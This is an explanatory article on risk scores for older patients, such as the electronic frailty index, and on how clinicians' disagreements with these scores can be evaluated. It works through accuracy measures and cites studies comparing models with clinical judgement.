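# Risk scores for older patients: using disagreements between algorithms and clinicians to improve the models

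## What does a risk score for an older patient do, and when does a clinician disagree with it?

A risk score is an estimate of how likely a patient is to have a particular outcome within a stated period, such as death within a year or an emergency admission within 30 days. A model (a statistical or machine-learning rule) usually calculates it from data already in the patient's health record. Hospitals, general practices and insurers use these scores for risk stratification, which is sorting patients into groups by their estimated chance of a bad outcome so that some can get extra care. A score that appears on a clinician's screen during a consultation is a form of clinical decision support, which is software that shows clinicians information or advice about a patient while they work.

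Doctors and nurses also estimate risk, using the patient's record, an examination and sometimes decades of acquaintance with the patient. Their estimate (clinical judgement) often differs from the model's, and any such difference is called a discrepancy. A health service that records discrepancies and what later happened to the patients could in principle use them to improve the model when retraining it, which means fitting it again on newer data. Whether that works depends on which estimate was right, and a discrepancy alone is not enough to determine that.

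Models for older people predict a fairly short list of outcomes: emergency admission, death, falls, delirium (sudden confusion, typically during an acute illness or after surgery), dementia, and place of discharge (whether a hospital patient will go home or need a care home). *Improving event prediction using general practitioner clinical judgement* (Parry, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey that found 39 tools in UK primary care for predicting emergency admission. The time spans run from days for delirium to many years for dementia.

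*Uptake of Clinical Decision Support Systems Among Health Care Professionals* (Exmann, Hiltunen and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 151 people who care for older patients in six European countries and the United States. About half used some form of decision support, but only 22% used a predictive tool. These figures are only a rough guide because the survey had about 20 hand-picked respondents per country.

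### From record to action

Mrs Harding, an invented patient, is 84, lives alone in an English town and takes seven medicines. Her general practice must by law take steps each year to identify every patient aged 65 or over with moderate to severe frailty, under a paragraph of the contract regulations headed *Patients living with frailty*. Frailty is a loss of reserve across several body systems, which leaves a person vulnerable to serious decline after a fairly minor illness. The only tool the regulations name is the electronic frailty index (eFI), but practices may use any other appropriate tool.

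Clegg, Bates and colleagues (2016), in *Development and validation of an electronic frailty index*, built the index from 36 "deficits": diseases, symptoms, signs, disabilities and abnormal test results that become more common with age. The software searches a patient's record for the codes for each deficit, counts the deficits present and divides by 36. Every deficit has the same weight, so a tremor adds as much as heart failure. Mrs Harding's record has codes for 14 deficits: high blood pressure, diabetes, atrial fibrillation, kidney disease, arthritis, osteoporosis, poor hearing, poor sight, incontinence, a fall, dizziness, disturbed sleep, a stomach ulcer and polypharmacy (here, five or more prescribed medicines). Her score is 14/36, or 0.39.

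A service flags a patient as high-risk when their score reaches a set threshold. The eFI counts scores above 0.12 as mild frailty, above 0.24 as moderate and above 0.36 as severe. Clegg and colleagues set these cut-offs by taking the 99th percentile of scores in their development data, 0.49, as the top of the scale and dividing the range below it into four equal bands. That put 12% of people aged 65 to 95 in the moderate band and 3% in the severe one. This is a reasonable way to divide up a population, but it doesn't show that a medication review starts to help at 0.36. Callahan (2025), in *Gerontologizing the Learning Health System*, describes an American version with 54 deficits and a top cut-off of 0.21.

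Mrs Harding's score is above the threshold for severe frailty. The regulations require an annual medication review for patients in that group and, where appropriate, a conversation about falls in the past year. Guidance for GPs in NHS England's *Electronic Frailty Index* adds a falls risk assessment if clinically appropriate. Some services might also give her a care manager to coordinate her care.

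A clinician is supposed to agree that she is frail before any of this happens. NHS England describes the eFI as a population tool that cannot establish whether a specific individual is frail, and asks for direct clinical assessment to confirm the diagnosis. For this, clinicians often use the Clinical Frailty Scale, which has nine points from "very fit" to "terminally ill" and is based on how the person lives day to day. According to the National Audit Office's *Primary and community healthcare support for people living with frailty* (2025), mild frailty gradually impairs shopping, cooking and housework; people with moderate frailty need help with all outside activities and often with bathing; and people with severe frailty tend to depend completely on others for personal care.

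The GP finds that Mrs Harding cooks for herself, bathes and dresses without help, and walks to the shop on good days. Her daughter does the heavy housework. On the clinical scale that is mild frailty, two bands below the eFI result. Part of the gap comes from three old codes. The dizziness dates from 2011, the bad sleep from the year her husband died, and the ulcer healed long ago. Without those codes she would score 11/36, or 0.31, which is moderate. The rest of the gap arises because the eFI counts diagnoses, while the GP looks at how she manages at home.

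### How to measure whether a score is any good

You need a group of patients with known outcomes, not just one, to tell whether a risk score works. In an invented example, a model predicts emergency admission within a year for 1,000 older patients and flags 200 of them. After a year, the practice checks each patient's record to see whether they went into hospital. That entry in the record is the outcome label, the recorded result that developers train a model to predict.

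| | Admitted within a year | Not admitted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as high-risk | 60 | 140 | 200 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 760 | 800 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the outcome whom the model flagged, here 60 of 100, or 60%. Specificity is the share of patients without the outcome whom the model did not flag, here 760 of 900, or 84%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who had the outcome, here 60 of 200, or 30%. A GP working through the flagged list notices positive predictive value most, because seven in ten patients on the list are not admitted to hospital that year. Positive predictive value also falls sharply when the outcome is rare. If only 20 of the 1,000 patients had an admission, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a positive predictive value of about 7%.

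All of these change when a service moves the threshold, whereas the AUC summarises ranking across every possible threshold. It is the chance that the model ranks a random patient who has the outcome above a random patient who does not, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Papers also call it the c-statistic, and a version that allows for the timing of outcomes is called the C-index. The table contains 100 × 900 = 90,000 such pairs. If the flag were the only information, the admitted patient would rank higher in 60 × 760 = 45,600 pairs and tie in 38,800. Counting each tie as half gives 65,000 / 90,000, or 0.72.

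Calibration is how closely predicted risks match observed rates. Of the 200 flagged patients, 60 were admitted. If the model gave them an average risk of 30%, it predicted that number correctly. If it gave them an average of 45%, it predicted 90 admissions. The ranking, and therefore the AUC, could be the same in both cases, but a GP who quoted the 45% to patients would overstate their risk.

Flags in real use can perform much worse than those in this table. Parry and colleagues flagged 3,968 of 31,392 patients of all ages in six Wolverhampton practices, using seven markers, which included three or more chronic conditions, moderate or severe frailty on the eFI, and living in a nursing home. The outcome was any A&E visit, emergency admission or death in the next 30 days. Sensitivity was 34%, specificity 88% and positive predictive value 6.7%. The paper's discussion describes the model as "good"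 because its AUC is above 0.70, but the AUC in its results is 0.61. The predictive value is low partly because few people have such an event in any given month.

The eFI ranks patients better than that over a year. In a validation sample of 207,720 people aged 65 to 95, Clegg and colleagues found AUCs of 0.72 for death, 0.74 for nursing home admission and 0.66 for unplanned hospital admission. The paper uses "calibration" to mean how much of the variation in outcomes the index explains, rather than how closely predicted risks match observed rates. An eFI score is not itself a predicted risk, so a score of 0.39 does not mean a 39% chance of any outcome. The scores would have to be converted into probabilities before they could be compared with observed rates.

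Its successor, the eFI2, does predict a defined outcome. Best, Shuweihdi, Alvarez and colleagues (2025) fitted it to 78,760 people aged 65 and over in Bradford, in *Development and external validation of the electronic frailty index 2*. The model predicts whether at least one of four events will happen within a year: a home care package, a hospital admission for a fall or fracture, a care home admission, or death. On 660,417 people in Wales, its C-index was 0.72, against 0.69 for the original, according to the British Geriatrics Society's *Electronic Frailty Index 2 (eFI2)* (2026). The calibration slope in Wales was 1.10. A slope above the ideal of 1 means that real risks were more spread out than the predicted ones.

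The eFI2 also weights its deficits and puts time limits on codes for problems that can resolve, so Mrs Harding's old dizziness code should stop counting towards her score. *The Electronic Frailty Index*, from the National Institute for Health and Care Research (NIHR), reports that the eFI2 has reached 60% of England's GPs. The NIHR's Yorkshire and Humber arm led the original work. The increase from 0.69 to 0.72 is modest, though, and GPs may still often have reason to disagree with the score.

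### Why older patients are hard to score

Much of what determines how an older patient will fare never reaches the GP record in usable form. Records cover diagnoses, prescriptions and test results well, but contain much less about whether a patient can manage the stairs, is starting to lose track of her tablets, or has family nearby. Nimmons, Clegg and Walters (2025), in *Using the new electronic frailty index (eFI2) to aid frailty identification*, accept that both versions of the index depend on what staff have entered, which may be out of date. Coding also differs between practices. NHS England warns that practices that have coded older people's problems more diligently, or have more complete electronic records, will tend to show more severe frailty. Two patients in the same state of health can therefore get different scores because they are registered with different practices.

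Illnesses in old age also affect one another. A diuretic that relieves heart failure can strain the kidneys and lower blood pressure enough to cause a fall. The eFI adds up such problems as though each were separate. More complex models can account for combinations, but each combination of four or five illnesses is rare, so even a large dataset has few examples of it.

Death also complicates the prediction of other outcomes, because a patient who dies in March cannot enter a care home in October. If an analyst treats that patient as someone who dropped out of the data, the model estimates the risk of care home admission in an imaginary population where nobody dies first, and that figure is too high for real patients. If the analyst counts the patient among those who stayed out of a care home, the estimated risk of admission is correct, but some of the sickest patients may come out as low-risk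 because they are likely to die first. Best and colleagues avoid the problem by making death one of their four outcomes, but a high eFI2 score therefore does not distinguish a patient who is likely to die from one who is likely to need help with washing.

Even a perfect estimate of risk would not settle whom to treat, because that also depends on expected benefit, the amount by which an intervention would improve a patient's chances. Suppose a care manager would cut one patient's chance of admission from 60% to 58%, and another's from 20% to 12%. The lower-risk patient gains four times as much. Nimmons and colleagues use the word "impactable" for people such as a mildly frail patient on many medicines who might gain a lot from a review. A 2019 NIHR protocol for an extended index, the eFI+, also aimed to identify the subgroups of frail people most likely to benefit from particular interventions,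 such as falls prevention and advance care planning.

The distinction matters in practice because some of the treatments are unproven. Parry and colleagues report only limited evidence from systematic reviews that actively managing high-risk patients reduces their use of urgent care, and some studies found that admissions rose after certain interventions. A GP who passes over the patient with the highest score may fully agree with the score but doubt that the treatment would help.

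### Advice, adjudication and departures from the score

In the loosest arrangement, the score is only advice. Pulse, a magazine for GPs, describes an alert that pops up during a consultation when the eFI flags the patient as potentially frail. The GP then decides whether the diagnosis fits. A GP who closes the alert may leave no record of disagreeing.

Adjudication is a more formal process in which a clinician reviews the score and confirms, raises or lowers it. In Wolverhampton, GPs sorted flagged patients into "Concern" and "No concern", so the researchers could compare the GPs' judgement with the flag and test it against outcomes. But 492 patients, about one in seven of the "No concern" entries, were put there by default because no GP reviewed them in time.

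English frailty coding is also meant to work as adjudication, with a clinician confirming what the eFI suggests. Some practices skipped the confirmation and entered the diagnosis for whole batches of patients based on the index alone. Pulse's *Mass diagnosing frailty does not meet contract requirements GPs warned* reports that NHS England told them this breached their contract. In batch-coded records, the index and the "clinical" diagnosis agree perfectly because no clinician took part, so those records can't be used to test the eFI's accuracy.

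A clinician can also leave the score unchanged but act against it. Mrs Harding's GP might skip the falls assessment because she had one last month, or arrange a care manager for a man whose score is well below the threshold but whose wife has just died. An override is any decision to change, reject or act against a model's output, so these decisions count, as does lowering a score in adjudication.

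A missing action is weaker evidence of disagreement. GPs diagnosed 226,000 people with severe frailty in 2024–25, and the National Audit Office found that only 16% had a recorded medication review and 18% a recorded falls risk assessment. GPs had already diagnosed these patients, so the roughly 190,000 missing medication reviews can hardly all mean that clinicians disagreed about frailty. Lack of time and miscoding are likelier reasons, since the national data omit work that staff entered under the wrong code.

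### Why a discrepancy does not show who is wrong

Broad, Carter and colleagues (2020), in *The Convergent Validity of the electronic Frailty Index (eFI)*, compared the eFI with nurses' ratings on the Clinical Frailty Scale. The 265 patients had a mean age of 85.6 and were all on community nursing caseloads in the south-east of England. The nurses did not know the eFI scores. The index put 91% of the patients in the moderate or severe range, while the nurses put 68% there. Seventy-six patients were in that range only by the index, and 14 only by the nurses' ratings. The two methods agreed on 175 patients (66%), but two raters assigning labels at random in the same proportions would agree on about 65%.

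The paper goes further than its data allow when it concludes that the eFI overestimates frailty and that clinicians should prefer the clinical scale. The study did not follow the patients to see who died, fell or went into hospital, so the claim of overestimation assumes that the nurses' ratings were right. The researchers also chose which eFI band corresponds to which point on the clinical scale, and a different choice would have changed the count of disagreements. Broad and colleagues note that the two methods agreed more closely in studies of younger and less frail groups.

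Clinicians also disagree with each other about who is frail. In *Diagnosis of Frailty after a Comprehensive Geriatric Assessment* (van Kempen, Melis and colleagues, 2015), family physicians and hospital geriatricians assessed the same 587 Dutch patients aged 70 and over. The geriatricians judged 50% of them frail and the family physicians 36%. They agreed on 76% of patients, compared with about 50% expected by chance. Most of the patients they disagreed about were in middling health. An eFI result that differed from one doctor's judgement would quite often have matched the other's.

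One patient's outcome reveals little about whether a risk estimate was accurate. If a model gives Mrs Harding a 30% chance of admission and she stays at home all year, the estimate may still be accurate, since seven in ten such patients should stay at home. Only the admission rate across many patients like her can count as evidence against it. A clinician's agreement with the score is also an unreliable sign of accuracy if the clinician saw the score first, because people tend to accept a system's output without enough independent checking, a tendency known as automation bias.

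The care that follows a flag can also change the outcome. If the GP instead accepts the eFI's flag, the medication review might stop a tablet that was making Mrs Harding unsteady, and she might not fall. Her record would then look the same as a false alarm, because it would show a flagged patient who came to no harm. If developers train the next version of a model on records like hers, it may give similar patients lower scores, and they may not get the review that prevented her fall. This is a feedback loop, in which a model's output changes care or records that then become the data for its successor.

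## How can a model be compared fairly with a clinician's judgement?

A model can be compared fairly with a clinician only if both assess the same patients at about the same time and predict the same outcome. Suppose Mrs Harding's GP says in January that he is worried about her. In March, after she has had a fall and two blood tests, a model calculates that she has a 40% chance of an emergency admission within a year. The model's estimate uses newer information. It also predicts a specific outcome, emergency admission, whereas the GP may have been worrying about her memory.

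The clinician should also give an estimate before seeing the score. The community nurses who rated frailty in south-east England met this condition, but the Wolverhampton GPs, who knew which patients the software had flagged, did not. (Whether clinicians improve a score by adjusting it after seeing it is a separate question.)

A model and a clinician rarely have the same information. Researchers can give both the same record to test which makes better use of it. Or they can let each use the information normally available to them, which for the clinician includes how the patient looks, breathes and talks, to test which would predict more accurately in practice. Either design is reasonable as long as the researchers state which one they used.

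Clinicians also vary in how well they predict outcomes, so a model that outperforms two doctors may only have outperformed two who predict poorly. *Externally validated and clinically useful machine learning algorithms to support patient-related decision-making* (2025), a review of cancer studies, found that each model was compared with an average of 12 clinicians (range 1 to 109). The number of patients who have the outcome matters too, because sensitivity is calculated only from those patients.

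### Why the AUC alone can mislead

Clinicians often answer yes or no, while a model usually gives a number. Suppose a GP reviews the 1,000 patients from the earlier example and names 200 as likely to have an emergency admission. Like the flag, the GP is right about 60 of them and misses 40 admissions. A new model sorts the same patients into four bands.

| Model's risk band | Patients | Admitted | Not admitted |
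|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| High | 100 | 20 | 80 |
| Middle | 300 | 30 | 270 |
| Low | 500 | 10 | 490 |

The AUC of a yes/no judgement is the average of its sensitivity and specificity, so the GP's is 0.72, the same as the flag's. Counting pairs as before gives the new model an AUC of 72,000 / 90,000, or 0.80. But if the practice has time to review 200 patients, the model does no better than the GP. Its top two bands contain 60 patients who go into hospital, as many as the GP's list. The model's AUC is higher because it ranks patients within the flagged and unflagged groups, which the GP wasn't asked to do.

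The AUC of a yes/no judgement also depends on how cautious the clinician is. A GP who named only the 100 patients in the model's highest band would have a sensitivity of 40% and a specificity of 93%. This would give an AUC of 0.67, even though the GP had ranked patients as well as the model.

One solution is to ask clinicians to estimate risk as a percentage. In *Acute internal medicine physicians' clinical intuition based on acute care telephone referral* (2024), hospital physicians used the referral call to estimate each patient's chance of dying within 31 days. The study included about 330 patients, some under 65, and 30 died. The physicians' AUC was 0.73. Because the physicians gave percentages, the researchers could also check calibration, and found that the physicians overestimated the risk on average and spread their estimates too widely.

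The other solution is to adjust the model's threshold until it flags as many patients as the clinicians did (matched workload) or catches the same share of outcomes (matched sensitivity). *Development of a Predictive Model for Identifying High-Risk Older Adults* (2026) used matched sensitivity to compare a model with ISAR (Identification of Seniors at Risk) in 1,313 emergency patients aged 70 and over. ISAR is a short questionnaire that nurses completed, so the model was compared with a structured tool, not with the nurses' own opinion. The outcome was death or at least three days of acute care within 90 days. With sensitivity fixed at 43%, the model flagged 23.3% of patients and ISAR flagged 29.1%. The model therefore gave about 76 fewer patients to follow up for the same number of correct flags, which is more useful to a department than the AUCs (0.73 for the model and 0.66 for ISAR).

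### Putting a price on false alarms

Matching doesn't settle how many false alarms are worth accepting. Decision-curve analysis deals with this by starting from the lowest risk at which a clinician would act, called the threshold probability, *p*. It then calculates the net benefit:

net benefit = (true positives − false positives × *p* / (1 − *p*)) / number of patients

A GP who would review anyone with at least a 20% risk accepts four needless reviews for each patient who would go into hospital, so each false alarm cancels out a quarter of a true positive. The GP's list of 200 scores 60 − 140 × 0.25 = 25 per 1,000 patients, and the model's top two bands also score 25. Reviewing everyone scores 100 − 900 × 0.25 = −125, and reviewing no one scores 0.

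Now suppose reviews are expensive, and the GP would only act at a risk of one in three. Each false alarm then subtracts half a true positive from the score. The list of 200 scores 60 − 70 = −10, which is worse than reviewing no one. The model would flag only its highest band, where the risk is 40%, and score 40 − 30 = 10. The model does better because the service can shorten the model's list when reviews cost more, though a GP asked for a shorter list might have managed that too. The result also depends on calibration. If the model overstated the second band's risk as 40%, it would flag both bands and score −10. The analyst repeats the calculation over a range of thresholds and plots a curve for each method.

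In *Integrating ISAR and CIRS with ED triage to predict 30-day adverse outcomes*, Liu, Li and colleagues applied decision-curve analysis to a model that combines ISAR with CIRS, a scale of illness burden, for older emergency patients in Wuhan. They report a favourable curve, but only a modest gain in discrimination over one of the scales alone.

### First impressions of older emergency patients

Researchers at Maastricht University Medical Centre in the Netherlands have studied clinicians' predictions in several ways. *Short-term mortality in older medical emergency patients can be predicted* (Zelis, Mauritz and colleagues, 2019) measured clinicians' judgement alone. The study recruited 602 medical patients aged 65 and over (median age 79) at the emergency departments of Maastricht and a second Dutch hospital. A nurse and a physician each filled in a questionnaire as soon as the patient arrived,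 before taking a history, examining the patient or seeing any test results. They rated from 1 to 5 how ill the patient was and how concerned they felt, and answered the "surprise question", which asks whether they would be surprised if the patient died in the next 30 days.

Sixty-six patients (11%) died within 30 days. The rating of concern had an AUC of 0.75 for both nurses and physicians, and the surprise question had an AUC of 0.73 for nurses and 0.74 for physicians. Patients' own ratings of their health and illness had lower AUCs, from 0.64 to 0.69. The clinicians' results are good for a first glance, especially as the physicians had a median of two years' experience and the nurses three.

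The nurses' and physicians' ratings both had an AUC of 0.75, but they flagged very different shares of patients. Zelis and colleagues chose the cut-off for each group that best balanced sensitivity and specificity, which was 3 for the nurses and 4 for the physicians. At those cut-offs, the nurses' ratings flagged 86% of the patients who died and about half of all patients, while the physicians' ratings flagged 55% of those who died and about a fifth of all patients. The nurses' lower cut-off could explain most of the gap in sensitivity, so the sensitivities alone do not show that nurses are much better at spotting dying patients.

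Nurses did predict loss of independence better than physicians, with an AUC of 0.81 against 0.72. Of the 422 patients who had been living independently and left hospital alive, 76 lost their independence, meaning that they went on to a nursing home, hospice, rehabilitation clinic or palliative care.

Nurses and physicians often disagreed about individual patients. When both said they would not be surprised if a patient died, 18 of 34 patients (53%) died. When only the nurse said so, 14% died, and when only the physician said so, 8% died. The overall death rate was 11%, so the patients they disagreed about had roughly average risk.

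The study has two weaknesses that probably make the clinicians look more accurate than they were. The analysis of the surprise question left out "I don't know" answers, which were presumably about patients whose outcomes were harder to predict. Staff also never asked 1,274 of the 2,109 eligible patients to take part. Zelis and colleagues checked 200 of these missed patients and found no evidence of selection bias, but 15% of them died, against 11% of those in the study, and more of them had cognitive impairment or delirium (39% against 29%). The study included no model, so it gives a benchmark for human judgement but no direct comparison.

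### Four doctors, 100 records and 13 deaths

*A comparison of machine learning models versus clinical evaluation for mortality prediction* (van Doorn, Stassen and colleagues, 2021) compared a model directly with four doctors. The patients were adults with sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, who had come to the Maastricht emergency department in 2015 or 2016. Their median age was about 71. The researchers trained the model on clinical data and laboratory results from the first two hours for 1,244 patients, and tested it on 100 others. The doctors, two consultants and two residents in acute internal medicine, read the same kind of data for those 100 in a simulated health record and predicted who would die within 31 days.

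The model had a sensitivity of 92% and a specificity of 78%, while the doctors averaged 72% and 74%. The reported AUCs, 0.85 for the model and 0.74 for the doctors, are each about the mean of the corresponding sensitivity and specificity. So van Doorn and colleagues compared yes/no answers on both sides, and the model gained no advantage from its finer ranking of patients. This part of the design is fair, but the result depends on the threshold they chose for the model, a predicted risk of 50%.

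Only 13 of the 100 patients died. The model identified 12 of them and the average doctor between nine and ten, so the 20-point gap in sensitivity amounts to fewer than three patients. The paper's 95% confidence interval for the model's sensitivity, 87% to 95%, is far too narrow for 13 deaths. A standard exact calculation gives 64% to almost 100%. Consultants identified more of the deaths than residents did, and agreement between pairs of doctors was weak to moderate.

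Van Doorn and colleagues accept that they may have underestimated the doctors, who could not see the patients. This did not affect the model's performance, because it uses only the record. A chart review of this kind can show who interprets a fixed set of data better, but not who would predict better in an emergency department, where a doctor can notice that a patient is grey and too breathless to finish a sentence.

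### A score and a doctor at the bedside

The hospital later ran a trial, MARS-ED, in which the doctors did see their patients. ReachMD's *MARS-ED Trial* (2026) reports results for 1,303 adults with a median age of 69, so the trial was not limited to older people. The model, RISKINDEX, uses only age, sex and laboratory results from the first two hours. The researchers randomly assigned 644 patients to a group whose physicians saw the score after making a full assessment and a preliminary plan. Physicians did not see the score for the other 659.

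Ninety patients died within 31 days. The model's AUC was 0.84, against 0.76 for physicians' ratings of severity, 0.74 for their ratings of concern and 0.73 for the surprise question. Physicians answered the surprise question with yes or no but gave the other two ratings on a scale of 1 to 10, according to *Machine learning for risk stratification in the emergency department (MARS-ED) study protocol*. A yes-or-no answer can't rank patients as finely as a 10-point scale, so the ratings are a better comparator. The model still ranked patients better than either rating did, with much less information than the doctors had. Its AUC was lower than in earlier tests at three other hospitals, for which the protocol reports a range of 0.88 to 0.98.

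The better ranking made almost no difference to care. The score differed from what physicians expected in about half of cases, but they changed the treatment plan for only one of 644 patients. Admissions and length of stay were similar in the two groups, though the trial was too small to detect most clinical effects.

A model also did better than nurses in a Mount Sinai study of emergency patients, not specifically older ones. It identified 70.8% of the patients who were later admitted, while nurses identified 64.8%, according to the trade publication DHInsights. Adding the nurses' predictions to the model's brought no improvement. However, admission depends partly on hospital staff's decisions, so the model may have learned whom they tend to admit as well as who was most ill.

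### When the standard is an expert's opinion

For some decisions, such as whether a patient should have gone home after surgery, no later event shows whether the model or the clinician was right. The SURGE-Ahead project at Ulm University Medical Center in Germany therefore used the opinion of two geriatricians as the standard.

In *Standard-of-care vs expert-recommended discharge destinations for geriatric surgical inpatients*, Leinert, Brefka and colleagues (2025) followed 169 surgical patients aged 70 and over, with a mean age of 80.5. A geriatrician visited each patient in the three days before discharge and recommended a destination: home, an acute geriatric unit, a rehabilitation facility or a nursing home. The surgical team did not see this recommendation. The actual destination matched the experts' final recommendation for 124 patients (73%). The experts would have sent 79 patients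 home and 75 to the acute geriatric unit, but the surgical teams sent 104 home and 41 to the unit.

In *Standard-of-care vs. machine learning-recommended discharge destinations for geriatric surgical inpatients*, Kocar, Rieger and colleagues (2026) then trained a model on the patients' records and geriatric assessments to reproduce the experts' recommendations. The model matched the experts' recommendations for 138 patients (82%), and the difference from usual care was narrowly statistically significant (p = 0.041).

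This comparison does not quite test a model against clinicians, because the researchers trained the model to match the geriatricians, while the surgical teams were trying to discharge their patients and did not know what the geriatricians had recommended. Practical constraints also affected the geriatricians' recommendations, which served as the standard. Of the nine patients for whom they recommended rehabilitation, three got that recommendation solely because of bed availability. The model chose rehabilitation for none of the nine.

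The 82% is probably also too high. Kocar and colleagues chose the model's settings using the same patients on whom they measured its accuracy, and they had no separate test group, as they acknowledge. The variables they considered include total length of stay, which nobody knows while the discharge decision is still open. They also report 85% for a "human-in-the-loop" version, but they calculated this without any human involvement by dropping the least certain 15% of predictions, assuming a geriatrician would review those patients, and measuring accuracy on the rest.

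Even perfect agreement with experts would not show that patients do better. Leinert and colleagues found some evidence of a link with readmission. Within three months, 24% of patients whose destination differed from the geriatricians' recommendation were back in hospital, against 10% of the others. The difference remained after adjustment for frailty, age and other factors. But the geriatricians had revised their recommendations at the end of the study, when they could see the three-month follow-up data. If a patient went home and was soon readmitted, the geriatricians could decide in hindsight that home had been the wrong choice, and the patient would then count as a mismatch. This may explain some of the link. Kocar and colleagues are now testing the model in a trial, which should show whether following its recommendations helps patients.

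### How well have disposition tools been validated?

A disposition decision is a choice about where a patient should go next, such as whether an ambulance crew should take someone to hospital or arrange care at home. Walsh, He and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Decision Support Tools in Older Adults When Considering Disposition Decisions*, reviewed tools that support these decisions for people aged 65 and over. They screened 990 articles and included ten, which covered seven tools, mostly checklists and protocols. Few of the tools had been formally validated, and there was little data on how accurately they sorted patients.

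The measures of success were often one-sided. Two studies of a Swedish tool for ambulance nurses counted how many patients sent elsewhere had to transfer to a main hospital within 24 hours. None did in a pilot with 94 participants, and 6.7% did in a randomised trial with 806. This measure identifies some patients whom the nurses should have taken to hospital straight away, but none of those they took there needlessly. After an American alert for older trauma patients on blood thinners was introduced, mortality fell from 3.1% to 0.9% in one study but rose from 1.6% to 4.8% in a later one. The later study had only 125 participants, so the rise probably represents an increase from one death to three.

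Comparing these tools cleanly with clinical judgement would be difficult, because three of the seven include the clinician's own opinion as an input. Walsh and colleagues write that judgement has outperformed strict adherence to decision tools in some contexts, and that clinicians may be right to override a tool because of a patient's preferences. They cite a single source for the first point, and they did not appraise the quality of the ten articles they reviewed.

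## Does prediction improve when clinicians adjust the score?

Medicare is the American public insurer for people aged 65 and over and some younger disabled people. Its Comprehensive Primary Care Plus programme for general practices required clinicians to review the calculated score, a step called adjudication.

Researchers can test whether clinicians' adjustments help by comparing how well the original and adjusted scores predict outcomes in the same patients. If the adjustments improve prediction, patients whose scores clinicians raise should have more bad outcomes than patients who started with the same score and kept it, and patients whose scores they lower should have fewer.

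### A small gain, and a larger one for death

Ricci, Sachs and colleagues (2021), in *Risk Stratification in Primary Care*, compared risk scores before and after clinicians adjusted them at Oregon Health & Science University. In the second half of 2018, clinicians there reviewed the scores of 47,940 adults, 23% of whom were 65 or over. The algorithm, from the health-record software company Epic, estimated each patient's chance of an emergency department visit or hospital admission in the next year. It then sorted patients into five categories, from 0 (a risk of 0–1%) to 4 (60–100%). Clinicians could move a patient up or down by one category. They left 85.7% of scores unchanged, lowered 7.5% and raised 6.8%.

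The researchers then compared the scores with what happened to the patients in 2019. Across all ages, the clinicians' adjustments raised the AUC from 0.684 to 0.689 for emergency visits, from 0.649 to 0.663 for admissions and from 0.721 to 0.753 for death. This means the adjusted scores correctly ranked about one more pair of patients in every 200 for emergency visits, and about three more in every 100 for death. All three differences were statistically significant, but even a trivial difference can be significant in a sample this large.

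The pattern was similar among the 11,199 patients aged 65 and over. The sensitivities treat only category 4 as high-risk.

| Outcome (age 65 and over) | AUC, Epic score | AUC, adjusted score | Sensitivity, Epic score | Sensitivity, adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency visit | 0.671 | 0.679 | 14.3% | 16.7% |
| Hospital admission | 0.663 | 0.683 | 15.3% | 19.1% |
| Death | 0.686 | 0.710 | 18.5% | 24.6% |

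Of these older patients, 297 died. The adjustments increased the number of deaths in category 4, the top category, from about 55 to about 73, which left three-quarters of the deaths outside it. The sensitivities are also hard to interpret, because moving more patients into category 4 would raise sensitivity even if clinicians picked them at random. The paper's main results don't include the number of patients in that category before and after the adjustments. The AUCs are better evidence, since raising scores at random would not improve the ranking.

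Even so, the gain for death probably overstates the value of the clinicians' adjustments, because Epic built the score to predict hospital use, not death. A model trained to predict death might have done as well as the adjusted score, or better, without taking any clinician's time.

Some of the gain may also have come from the algorithm itself. Category 3 covers risks from 20% to 59%, and clinicians could see the exact percentage. A doctor who moved a patient with a 59% risk into category 4, and left one with a 20% risk in category 3, would improve the ranking without knowing anything else about either patient. Ricci and colleagues compared the adjusted categories with the original ones. Comparing them with the percentages would have shown how much the clinicians added.

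The paper also reports that 74% of patients whose scores clinicians lowered had no emergency visit, admission or death, while 32% of those whose scores they raised had at least one. So 26% of the patients with lowered scores had a bad outcome, compared with at most 22% of the whole cohort (the sum of the separate rates for the three outcomes). This is probably because a score of 0 can't be lowered, so these patients started with higher scores than average. Without the rate among patients who had the same starting scores and kept them, we can't tell from the 26% whether clinicians were right to lower the scores.

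The follow-up could have missed some correct predictions in two ways. The study counted only events in 2019, so if a patient reviewed in July died in October 2018, the death would not count. Deaths soon after a review may be the easiest to foresee. The study also counted emergency visits and admissions only at the university's own hospital.

### Were the clinicians predicting risk?

Clinicians were more likely to raise the scores of older patients and those on many medicines. After allowing for other characteristics, the odds of a raised score were 2.55 times as high for patients aged 65 and over as for those aged 18 to 35, and 4.87 times as high for patients on 11 or more medicines as for those on three or fewer. Increases were also more likely for patients with poorly controlled diabetes (odds ratio 1.89), a positive depression screen (1.57) or a raised blood marker of heart failure (1.56),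 and for patients who were male (1.24) or Black (1.26).

Much of this information was already in the health record. The inputs Ricci and colleagues list for the Epic score include insurance status, past hospital use and 12 diagnoses, but not age or the number of medicines. So clinicians may have improved the score partly by adding ordinary data that the algorithm did not use.

In interviews, nine clinicians thought aloud as they reviewed scores and raised considerations that are harder to find in a patient's record. One wanted a lower score for a woman who was about to go hiking at Machu Picchu. Another lowered the score of a man with bad asthma and unexplained anaemia from 2 to 1 because the man worked in the drug industry and understood his illnesses. The clinicians also felt that the algorithm gave too little weight to disease severity, mental illness, trauma and addiction.

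Clinicians also sometimes raised a score to get a patient extra services, regardless of how high they thought the risk was. One clinician left the score of a depressed man with prostate cancer unchanged because the man would not engage with a care manager. Another saw no point in raising the score of a patient with repeated bowel obstructions: "It's nothing I'm going to have any impact on." These may be sensible decisions about who would benefit from help, but they make the adjusted score a less reliable measure of who will end up in hospital.

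The clinics also used the adjusted score to help choose patients for care management. As with Mrs Harding's medication review, help that kept a patient out of hospital would make a raised score look like a mistake. But if a care manager noticed a problem and sent the patient to the emergency department, the raised score would look correct. Nobody knows which happened more often, so the true gain could be larger or smaller than the reported one.

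### The opposite result in an older group

Penn Medicine, a health system in Philadelphia, took part in the same Medicare programme and got a worse result. In *Predictive Performance and Algorithmic Equity*, Weissman, Crane-Droesch and colleagues (2022) studied 94,546 Medicare patients with a median age of 71. Penn clinicians could adjust a different Epic score, which ran from 0 to 15. The outcome was a hospital admission or emergency visit within six months. The adjusted score explained less of the variation in outcomes than the original score did, among both white and Black patients.

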